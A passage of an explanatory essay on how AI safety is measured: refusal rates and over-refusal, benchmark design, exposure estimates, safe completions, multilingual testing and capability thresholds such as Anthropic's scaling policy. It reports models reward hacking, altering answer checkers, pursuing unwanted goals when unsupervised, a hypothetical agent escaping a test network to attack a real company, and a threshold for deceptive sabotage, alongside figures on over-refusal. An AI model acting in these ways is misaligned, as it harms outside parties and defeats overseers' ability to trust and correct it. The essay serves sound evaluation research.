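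People disagree much more about which harms should count as safety problems. Silva and Oduro point out that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most would not require extra safeguards if a model discriminated against Black users in housing or employment. The frameworks of the chip company NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere do cover discrimination. Companies wrote these frameworks themselves, much as programmers chose definitions of fairness without a public process.

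Everyday safety decisions involve conflicts between values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of a system that moderates online posts and has to weigh free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Spizzirri argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict without resolving it. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that such conflicts have no correct set of weights. Many philosophers would dispute that, but even someone who believes correct weights exist has to persuade others to accept them.

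People who agree that an outcome would be catastrophic can also disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Two people who equally fear a pandemic may disagree about whether to release a model that would help thousands of medical researchers but slightly increase the chance of an attack. Safety therefore differs from fairness in how much people agree on the worst outcomes, but much less in how much they agree on what to do.

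### Outputs that are harmful anywhere

A pretrial risk score harms nobody until a person acts on it. Producing child sexual abuse material, however, is wrong whatever anyone does with it afterward, so a model's refusals to produce it are direct evidence about safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original examples of this category included sexual images of people who had not consented, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether someone has consented. To refuse all such images, it would have to refuse all intimate imagery. They still think this is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

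The cut-off for flagging defendants explains the difference. If helping with a bad request does *c* times as much harm as refusing a good one, a developer does the least total harm by refusing a type of request when more than 1/(1 + *c*) of those requests are bad. Suppose one email request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Refusing them all makes sense only if *c* is more than 999. If one request in four for an intimate image lacks consent, refusing them all makes sense if *c* is more than 3. Every request for child sexual abuse material is bad, so refusing does the least harm whatever the value of *c*.

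For most other requests, the share that is bad depends on who uses the product. A medical school's anatomy program and an anonymous website might receive the same request for an image of a naked body. Refusing it could be a mistake in the anatomy program but sensible on the website. The developer has to learn that share from the setting, just as a court has to learn how its flags will affect people.

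### A model's own tendencies

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the model lacking information about its user. That information matters much less if the model deceives the people supervising it or cheats on a task, because an honest user would not want it to do either.

The pretrial tool described earlier adds up points and cannot look for another way to get a good accuracy figure. Language models sometimes do something like this. McDermid and colleagues note that when OpenAI tested its o1 model, the model's written reasoning helped testers find new instances of reward hacking.

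A tendency to cheat when nobody is checking can be a fact about a model even though it appears only in certain conditions, just as solubility is a fact about sugar even though sugar dissolves in water and not in oil. Spizzirri cites work by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models pursued unwanted goals far more often when they could act on their own than in supervised tests. Testers have to try many conditions to find such a tendency, and it may then appear in any product that creates the conditions that trigger it.

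A system-safety engineer could reply that such a tendency has causes outside the model. For example, a company in a hurry may have trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. That would be a good reason to examine the company, and doing so might prevent the next model from learning the same tendency. But the existing model would still have the tendency when used in a hospital or a bank.

### When the model acts for itself

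A fair score could lead to unfair detention because the judge did not always follow it. If a court followed the tool automatically, the court's error rate would equal the tool's. Similarly, when nobody reviews an AI system's actions, what it does depends more directly on the model, and there is nobody to catch its mistakes.

Spizzirri makes a similar distinction. He thinks a fixed set of values is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor, but becomes dangerous in an autonomous system, which can change the world its designers chose those values for.

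A hypothetical example shows what could happen when a system acts on its surroundings. A developer tests how well an AI agent, a model that can carry out actions on a computer, can break into other machines. The developer uses a practice network that it believes is sealed off from the internet, but one connection is still open. The agent uses that connection to break into the server of a real company that has nothing to do with the test.

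A defender of the system view would point out that the developer drew an abstraction boundary around the test, but the agent could cross it and reach the rest of the internet. The same conduct in a properly sealed test would have harmed no outside company.

But the model's conduct also contributed to the break-in at the company. A model that had kept to its assigned task would have done no damage in the same faulty test. Either a better boundary or better conduct could have prevented the harm, so blaming only one of them would be misleading.

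The developer could find out how much the model matters by running two models 100 times each against simulated targets, under the same conditions. Suppose the first attacks targets outside its task in 20 runs and the second in 5. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the difference very probably comes from the models.

A model that is better at breaking into other systems is probably also better at finding gaps in the one that contains it. So we probably can't measure the model's conduct and the strength of the boundary separately and multiply the results to get the risk of a real attack. If the first model attacks outside targets in 20% of runs and one test in 100 has a gap, multiplying gives a risk of 0.2% per run, but that figure assumes the two are unrelated.

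## What does a refusal rate say about safety?

A refusal rate is the share of requests on a particular list that a model refused. It is useful for comparing two models, or two versions of the same model, on that list. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm a model causes, because the harm also depends on how often people make such requests and what they do with the answers.

### How a refusal test works

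Researchers start with a set of prompts, most of which a model should decline, such as a request for help laundering money. They send each prompt to the model, and a grader decides which responses are refusals. The grader can be a person but is often another language model, since a large test produces thousands of responses.

Some tests count harmful answers instead of refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also change the subject or produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

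A model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything scores a perfect refusal rate. A careful test therefore also includes harmless requests that look like harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Refusing one of these is called over-refusal. The table shows invented results for four models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
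|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses any request with a word such as "kill" | 70% | 80% |
| Tells most of them apart | 90% | 10% |

The model that refuses everything scores best in the first column, and the one that answers everything scores best in the second. We can tell only by comparing the columns that the keyword model does worse than refusing at random, because it refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

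The over-refusal rate is a false positive rate, with refusals instead of flags, so the base rate matters here too. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful and another 10,000 are harmless but look harmful. The last model in the table would refuse 900 of the harmful requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones that look harmful. More than half of its refusals would be of harmless requests.

### What safety benchmarks measure

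For their review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They read the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160, and they continued to 210 to confirm this. Two researchers first practised labelling on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements. The team then divided the work, and a second member checked each person's labels.

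They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training). Only two test for risks nobody had foreseen.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) report a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only result. Such a rate can count an insult and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) test a single exchange, although a real user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent.

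Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as trends. Reading until no new patterns appear works well for finding what kinds of test exist, but less well for measuring how common each kind is. The sample also includes tests of bias and privacy, so the 79% is not the share of benchmarks that report refusal rates.

### From refusals to exposure

A refusal test usually gives every category of harm its own batch of prompts, however rarely people ask about it. Yu and colleagues propose to correct for this by weighting the failures by prevalence, the share of real requests that belong to the category:

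estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The refusal rates came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For sexual content, the formula gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593, or about 0.0115, which is 11,500 unrefused requests per million.

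| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These rates come from the paper's appendix, where they agree with the results. A table in the main text gives violence and extremism the refusal rate and result that belong to sexual content, and vice versa. With that table's rates, the formula would give about 0.0015 for violence and extremism and 0.0090 for sexual content, and neither figure matches the printed result.

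Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. The estimated exposure is about 1,000 times as high for sexual content, mainly because people ask for it almost 120 times as often.

The weighting leaves the ranking of models unchanged within one category, but adding up the categories can reverse it, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of all test prompts, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 70.9%. Over the four weighted categories, however, Opus would fail to refuse about 20,000 requests per million and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests.

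This doesn't make Llama the safer model. Sexual content dominates the total, and much of it may be fiction that hurts nobody, whereas one answer to an extremist could contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues accept that exposure is still not harm, and note that doubling the failures on extremism could far more than double the damage.

The estimates are also limited because the models are several generations old and WildChat's users don't represent the general public. The formula also assumes that the sexual requests in WildChat are about as hard to refuse as those in AIR 2024. If most of them were milder, the benchmark's refusal rate wouldn't apply to them.

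Yu and colleagues used a copyright example to show how to get from exposure to harm. GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of jailbreak prompts that asked it to violate copyright. They multiplied this rate by four other numbers: the share of real queries that use jailbreaks (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of about $31,600. The result is a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate came from a safety benchmark. One of the other four numbers was a stand-in, because they had no reliable estimate of how many jailbreaks concern copyright.

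In their most recent example, they graded replies by models from 2026 to American teenagers with mental-health problems for qualities such as empathy. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused an injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, so they estimated 46,200 inadequate replies a month from GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 from Claude Sonnet 5. These totals depend on an assumption about how often teenagers ask. The example also shows why refusing is not always safe, since a bare refusal would be a poor reply to a suicidal teenager.

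### The same answer for different users

A refusal test considers only a prompt and a response, and abstracts away the person who typed the prompt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this omission can matter. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anybody might ask, then put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

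People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then described imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for an unspecified user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

For an unspecified user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the grader had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

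The same answer can deserve different scores depending on the user's circumstances. For example, a model might advise someone to put all her spare money towards her credit card debt. This is sound advice if she has savings, but if she has none and needs regular medication, she may be unable to pay for her medication next month.

Because users might mention such things themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the prompt. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader without the profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that users said they would be most likely to disclose, and it made no significant difference which set was added.

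No expert checked the grader's ratings, and a language model may be more likely to rate an answer as dangerous after reading about somebody's troubles. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Even so, a refusal rate would not detect the problem, because nobody expects a model to refuse a question about credit card debt, and a refusal could leave a poor person with no advice.

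### Testing in other languages

A refusal rate measured in English may not hold in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. They gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages, and human graders decided whether each response was acceptable.

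On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The gap was larger for some kinds of prompt, such as jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On prompts involving private information, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

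Changing the language affected the measurement as well as the models. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided outright refusals, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative without declining. A grader that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" would count some of these responses as failures.

Vij and colleagues also had a language model grade the responses. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and the disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. If a model scores five points lower on safety in Japanese than in English on an automated test, grading errors could account for the whole difference.

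Translating the prompts also left open which law applied. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and customs applying to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

The institutes ran each prompt only once in most languages, used few graders, and tested two models that are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and finds only one later joint test, of AI agents, in July 2025.

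*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a more recent, smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model that anyone can download. The model produced no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have reported a perfect score. When given the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it produced between five and eight unsafe responses per language, or 35 out of 375 in total. Software translated the requests and graded the responses, so some of the labels may be wrong.

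Anyone who reuses a set of prompts also adopts its creators' view of what is harmful. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways, 32 of which treat this mainly as a matter of safety constraints. Dönmez and Falenska found that such work often takes its standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether they suit the new users or purpose. They base this on a close reading of representative papers and don't give a count.

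### Who decides what is harmful?

One prompt in the multilingual test was about whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model's answer explained what a laboratory would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and came with a warning. The human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user. Although the graders agreed on what the answer contained, they applied different standards for what counts as helping someone invade another person's privacy.

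Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues also cite research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. A refusal rate doesn't show such disagreements, because it is calculated from a single label for each response.

Suppose that 20% of men and 80% of women consider a response harmful. A panel of 70 men and 30 women would produce 38 votes for "harmful" out of 100, and the majority would label the response harmless. A panel of 30 men and 70 women would produce 62 votes, and the majority would label it harmful. The researchers would use the same formula for the refusal rate in both cases, but the result would depend on whom they recruited.

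The developer often decides which refusals count as correct. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse if the user seemed, from the prompt, to want advice or instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company replaced this with a policy based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. A model that declined to give one would be over-refusing under this policy, though the same refusal would have been correct under a strict reading of the old one.

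### Training for the test

Developers who publish refusal rates have a reason to train their models to score well on them, and a model can learn to do that without becoming safer. Yu and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

OpenAI's researchers gave their own model o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

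Yuan and colleagues conclude that refusal training makes a model attend to the user's apparent intent. This works against people who state a bad purpose but not those who hide it, so a benchmark full of openly malicious prompts would give such a model a high score and miss its main weakness. People can also reword a refused request, but 89% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed data.

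An unreliable grader can make the problem worse. In the multilingual test, the automated and human graders disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automated grader often accepted these responses. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 test prompts, and a developer trains it against a grader that accepts such responses. If the model learns to open half of those answers with a warning, its reported failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, although users get the same information. The institutes did not show that this had happened to either of their models, but both models produced warnings of this kind.

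### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completion, a training method meant to avoid the choice between full compliance and refusal. The model learns to give as much help as the company's policy allows, which may be a full answer, a general overview without usable detail, or a refusal with an explanation and a suggested alternative.

During training, one grader scores each response's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is *h* × *s*. The scores below are invented.

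| Response to a request with both good and bad uses | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and a legal alternative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General overview | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal now gets almost no reward, so training no longer favors refusing everything. But the response in the last row gets the highest reward, because multiplying the scores lets a gain in helpfulness make up for a small breach of the policy. Whether training pushes a model to breach the policy depends on how severely the safety grader marks down borderline answers.

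Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways.

In the controlled experiment, safe completions made the model safer on requests with both good and bad uses. The model stayed about as safe on openly malicious requests, except for a small decline on those about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests with both good and bad uses, and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

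The failures also became less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts about dangerous biology, including harmless look-alikes, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A pass-or-fail rate would not show this difference.

OpenAI designed the method and the tests, and its own models did most of the grading. A bare refusal received the lowest possible mark for helpfulness, so some of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts came from the scale itself. The human evaluation is better evidence. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained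 model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. This suggests a clear gain in helpfulness and at most a small one in safety.

With this method, a developer changes the frame by moving attention from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer. The user and the consequences are still outside the frame. An ordinary-looking email written for a phishing attack would pass, and so would debt advice that is wrong for the person who asked.

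It also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. Suppose an old model refuses 90% of a set of risky prompts and gives unsafe answers to the other 10%. Its successor refuses 40%, answers 55% with safe overviews and gives unsafe answers to the other 5%. The refusal rate has fallen by 50 points, but the number of unsafe answers has halved.

However, OpenAI still wants its models to refuse anyone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on constructive answers, but its own method tries to improve the wording of refusals without changing which requests a model refuses.

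### What a refusal rate can establish

A refusal rate is most useful for comparing models when nothing else changes. If a developer runs the same 1,000 harmful prompts through two versions of a model, with the same grader, and the refusal rate drops from 95% to 90%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the new version has weakened its refusals, and the developer can look for the cause before releasing it. With only 100 prompts, the same drop could easily be chance. If the developer switched to safe completions between versions, someone also has to read the responses, because the new version may be giving harmless overviews instead of refusing. Yu and colleagues also accept that raw rates can be used to compare models.

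A refusal rate is most informative about safety where any output is harmful, as with child sexual abuse material. For other requests, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model gives detailed help to someone who openly asks how to hurt people, its developer knows that the safeguard has failed, whoever the users are. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but a model that fails 4% of the time would also get a perfect result on a test of that size about once in 20 attempts. If a service received 10,000 such requests a day, that failure rate would mean 400 unsafe answers, even if nobody tried a jailbreak or another language.

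## What does a capability threshold say about danger?

A model that crosses a capability threshold has an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe. Crossing the threshold does not show how likely the catastrophe is, because that also depends on who can use the model, how often they try to do harm and what obstacles they face. Developers still set thresholds because they can often measure an ability before they know how people will use it.

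People who test for a capability threshold try to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse, since a determined user might get past the refusals or steal the model. A refusal test instead measures what the model declines to do.

### From a scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds. The one for known chemical and biological weapons works roughly like this:

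1. The developer imagines a route to catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to release a known pathogen but doesn't know how to produce it.
2. The developer names the ability that would remove the obstacle. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it.
3. Researchers test the model, for instance by asking it questions about laboratory work.
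4. Senior staff judge whether the results show the ability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say.
5. If they decide that the model has the ability, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain software that blocks dangerous exchanges, controls on which users are exempt from it, and protections against theft of the model. According to GovAI, it makes this promise whatever its competitors do.

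The hardest step is getting from test results to a judgement. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had reached a threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or give false alarms. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. By early 2026, this had become difficult in biology. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The passes did not show that the risk was high either, and the company calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

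"Help" also needs a comparison with what people could do without the model. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its "High" level in biology. A fixed date lets evaluators notice small gains that add up. For example, if a novice starts with a 2% chance of success and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.25, it reaches almost 5% after four models, even though no model adds much to its predecessor.

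The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This criterion requires no test of ability, and the developer of a model that meets it has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

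People can apply this rule without interpreting the word "significantly", but it uses training compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for danger. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability next year with a third of the compute, the new model will fall below the threshold.

### Does an ability belong to the model?

Capability is more a property of the model itself than fairness is. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, unless background conditions were unfavourable. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have defended a similar account. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a capability from a propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to guide someone through making a bioweapon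 and still tend not to do so.

On this account, testers can compare two models under the same conditions and attribute the difference to the models. They cannot test the fairness of a pretrial risk score this way, because it depends on what a judge does with the score. But testers still have to decide what it means for a piece of software to try, and which conditions are unfavourable for it.

A language model by itself only produces text. To use a computer, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies information, stores notes and turns its text into actions. If a model fails a long task because it has nowhere to store notes, one tester may conclude that it lacks the ability, and another that the conditions were unfavourable.

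The choice of harness can greatly change a score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model sees.

The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because a shared harness removes one difference between them. The higher figure may matter more for a threshold, because a capable attacker would use whatever harness worked best. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger, but if a developer had set a danger threshold at 80% on a similar test, Astra would have scored well below or well above it depending on the harness.

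Simpler testing choices also affect the score. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the first year of its policy some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer, though it considered the risk of a large underestimate to be low. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The single-attempt score therefore greatly understates what the model can do for a user who can recognise a successful answer.

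The scoring rule can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, often reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's work.

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of them, for instance by altering the program that checks its answers. Its success rate is 60% if the testers count cheating as success, 45% if they count it as failure, and 53% (45 out of 85) if they discard those 15 tasks. None of these rules is obviously wrong. A tester who wants to know whether the model can complete the tasks without cheating should count cheating as failure, but one who worries about a model outwitting its supervisors might find the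 cheating more alarming than an honest success.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so Anthropic writes of a "capability or usage threshold". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and deceive well enough to carry out disastrous sabotage. A model that only chats with customers would probably not meet this description, but the same model might if an AI company let it write the code that trains its successor. This threshold comes much closer to what Selbst and colleagues recommend for fairness, since part of it describes the organisation around the model.

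### Ability and uplift

Uplift is how much having the model increases a person's success at a task. A model could answer biology questions very well and still provide little uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow its instructions.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the group with the models (5.2%) completed the whole set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

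The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, which is a reason not to infer danger directly from a model's test scores. But so few novices finished that the trial is weak evidence that the models didn't help, and it does not rule out that they doubled a novice's chance of finishing. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

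Trials like this also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results are published. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives this as one reason the evidence remains ambiguous. A result for novices is also weak evidence about Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates. Such a team could ask better questions and act on more of the answers, or it could already know most of what the model can provide.

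### Equal ability, unequal risk

Even a precise measurement of uplift, such as finding that a model raises the chance that a single attempt at some attack succeeds from 2% to 3%, would not measure risk.

| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without the model | 2 | 200 |
| Successes with the model | 3 | 300 |
| Added by the model | 1 | 100 |

The model has the same ability and provides the same uplift per attempt in both columns, but it causes 100 times as much harm in the right-hand one. The left-hand column may be realistic for an attack that few people would ever want to carry out, while the right-hand column is closer to online fraud.

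These figures also assume that the model doesn't affect how many people try. If 100 people would have tried anyway and the model encourages another 100, six succeed instead of two. Only one of the four additional successes comes from the original 100 getting better at it. The other three come from people the model encouraged to try. Researchers who measure how well volunteers do an assigned task can't detect this effect, because all the volunteers try.

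Safeguards reduce the number of successes the model adds. If they keep the model from nine tenths of the people behind the 10,000 attempts, 9,000 attempts succeed at the old rate of 2% and 1,000 at the new rate of 3%. That makes 210 successes, so the model adds ten instead of 100. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

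Finally, the table counts all successes equally. Yu and colleagues follow safety engineers in defining risk as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood. If the single success in the left-hand column is an attack that could kill a million people, it matters far more than 100 stolen passwords in the other column. This is why thresholds mainly cover catastrophic weapons, even though few people would try to make them.

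This is also why a laboratory trial may never detect the uplift that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, about 50 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

### Whose defences does a threshold assume?

A capability threshold contains assumptions about the world the model will enter, and these may fail somewhere else, which is the portability trap again. For example, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns models that can replace scarce human expertise, because expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. The word "currently" limits that claim to present conditions. In a country where suppliers check every order for dangerous biological material, expertise might be only one barrier among several, and a model that replaced it would add less risk. If the checks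 stopped, the same model would be more dangerous.

In a simpler example from computer security, a company announces a flaw in its software and issues a fix. Attackers can then study the announcement and write a program that exploits the flaw. Suppose a model can do this in five days. A bank that installs fixes within two days is safe from that program, but a small hospital that takes 60 days is exposed for 55 of them. The table shows what happens as models get faster.

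| Time the model needs | Bank's exposure | Hospital's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | none | 55 days |
| 3 days | none | 57 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 59 days |

If a developer set the threshold at two days, it would mark the point at which models become dangerous to the bank, but the hospital would have needed protection long before that. One global threshold cannot suit both. Developers also know more about the defences of large technology companies and banks than about those of small hospitals.

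Anthropic recognises part of this difficulty. It recommends that developers guard powerful models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. The required safeguard therefore varies with the attackers, even though the capability level that triggers it is the same for everyone.

A cautious developer could set the threshold to protect the weakest defender. The hospital would then have the protection it needs, but the developer might have to restrict a model that helps the bank's own staff find and fix flaws. Somebody has to decide whose safety matters more, and they can't do that by measuring the model's speed.

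### Who decides what "significantly" means?

Anthropic does not define "significantly help" numerically. A rise in the success rate from 2% to 3% sounds small if described as one percentage point but large if described as a 50% increase. A test of statistical significance cannot settle how much help is enough, because even a trivial amount would pass the test in a large enough trial.

The people who interpret the word work for the company whose model is under review. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The policy includes some checks. At least 200 employees can read the full version of each risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company's board must approve changes to the policy. Anthropic writes that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers need to argue that their systems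 are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

However, outside review is mandatory only if a report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be past its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below this threshold, the outside review that could correct the mistake is not required, although a trust that oversees the company can still request it.

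Anthropic has also revised the wording as models have improved. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for new kinds of weapon at models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, with a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has required a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, enabling a well-funded team to do everything from design to release, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its best member might therefore meet only the April threshold, while one that makes a COVID-sized attack possible might meet only the current one. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the scenario of concern more closely.

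The threshold for automated research looks more mathematical. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI also meets it by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate, so that two years of progress happen in one. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in a year, not 18 times.

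The threshold also depends on which rate is doubled. In April, Anthropic compared the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress on some index peaked at a sustained 10 points a year before AI helped much, would have slowed to 6 by now without AI, and is now running at 13 with it. That is more than double 6, so it meets the April threshold, but the July wording requires 20 points a year.

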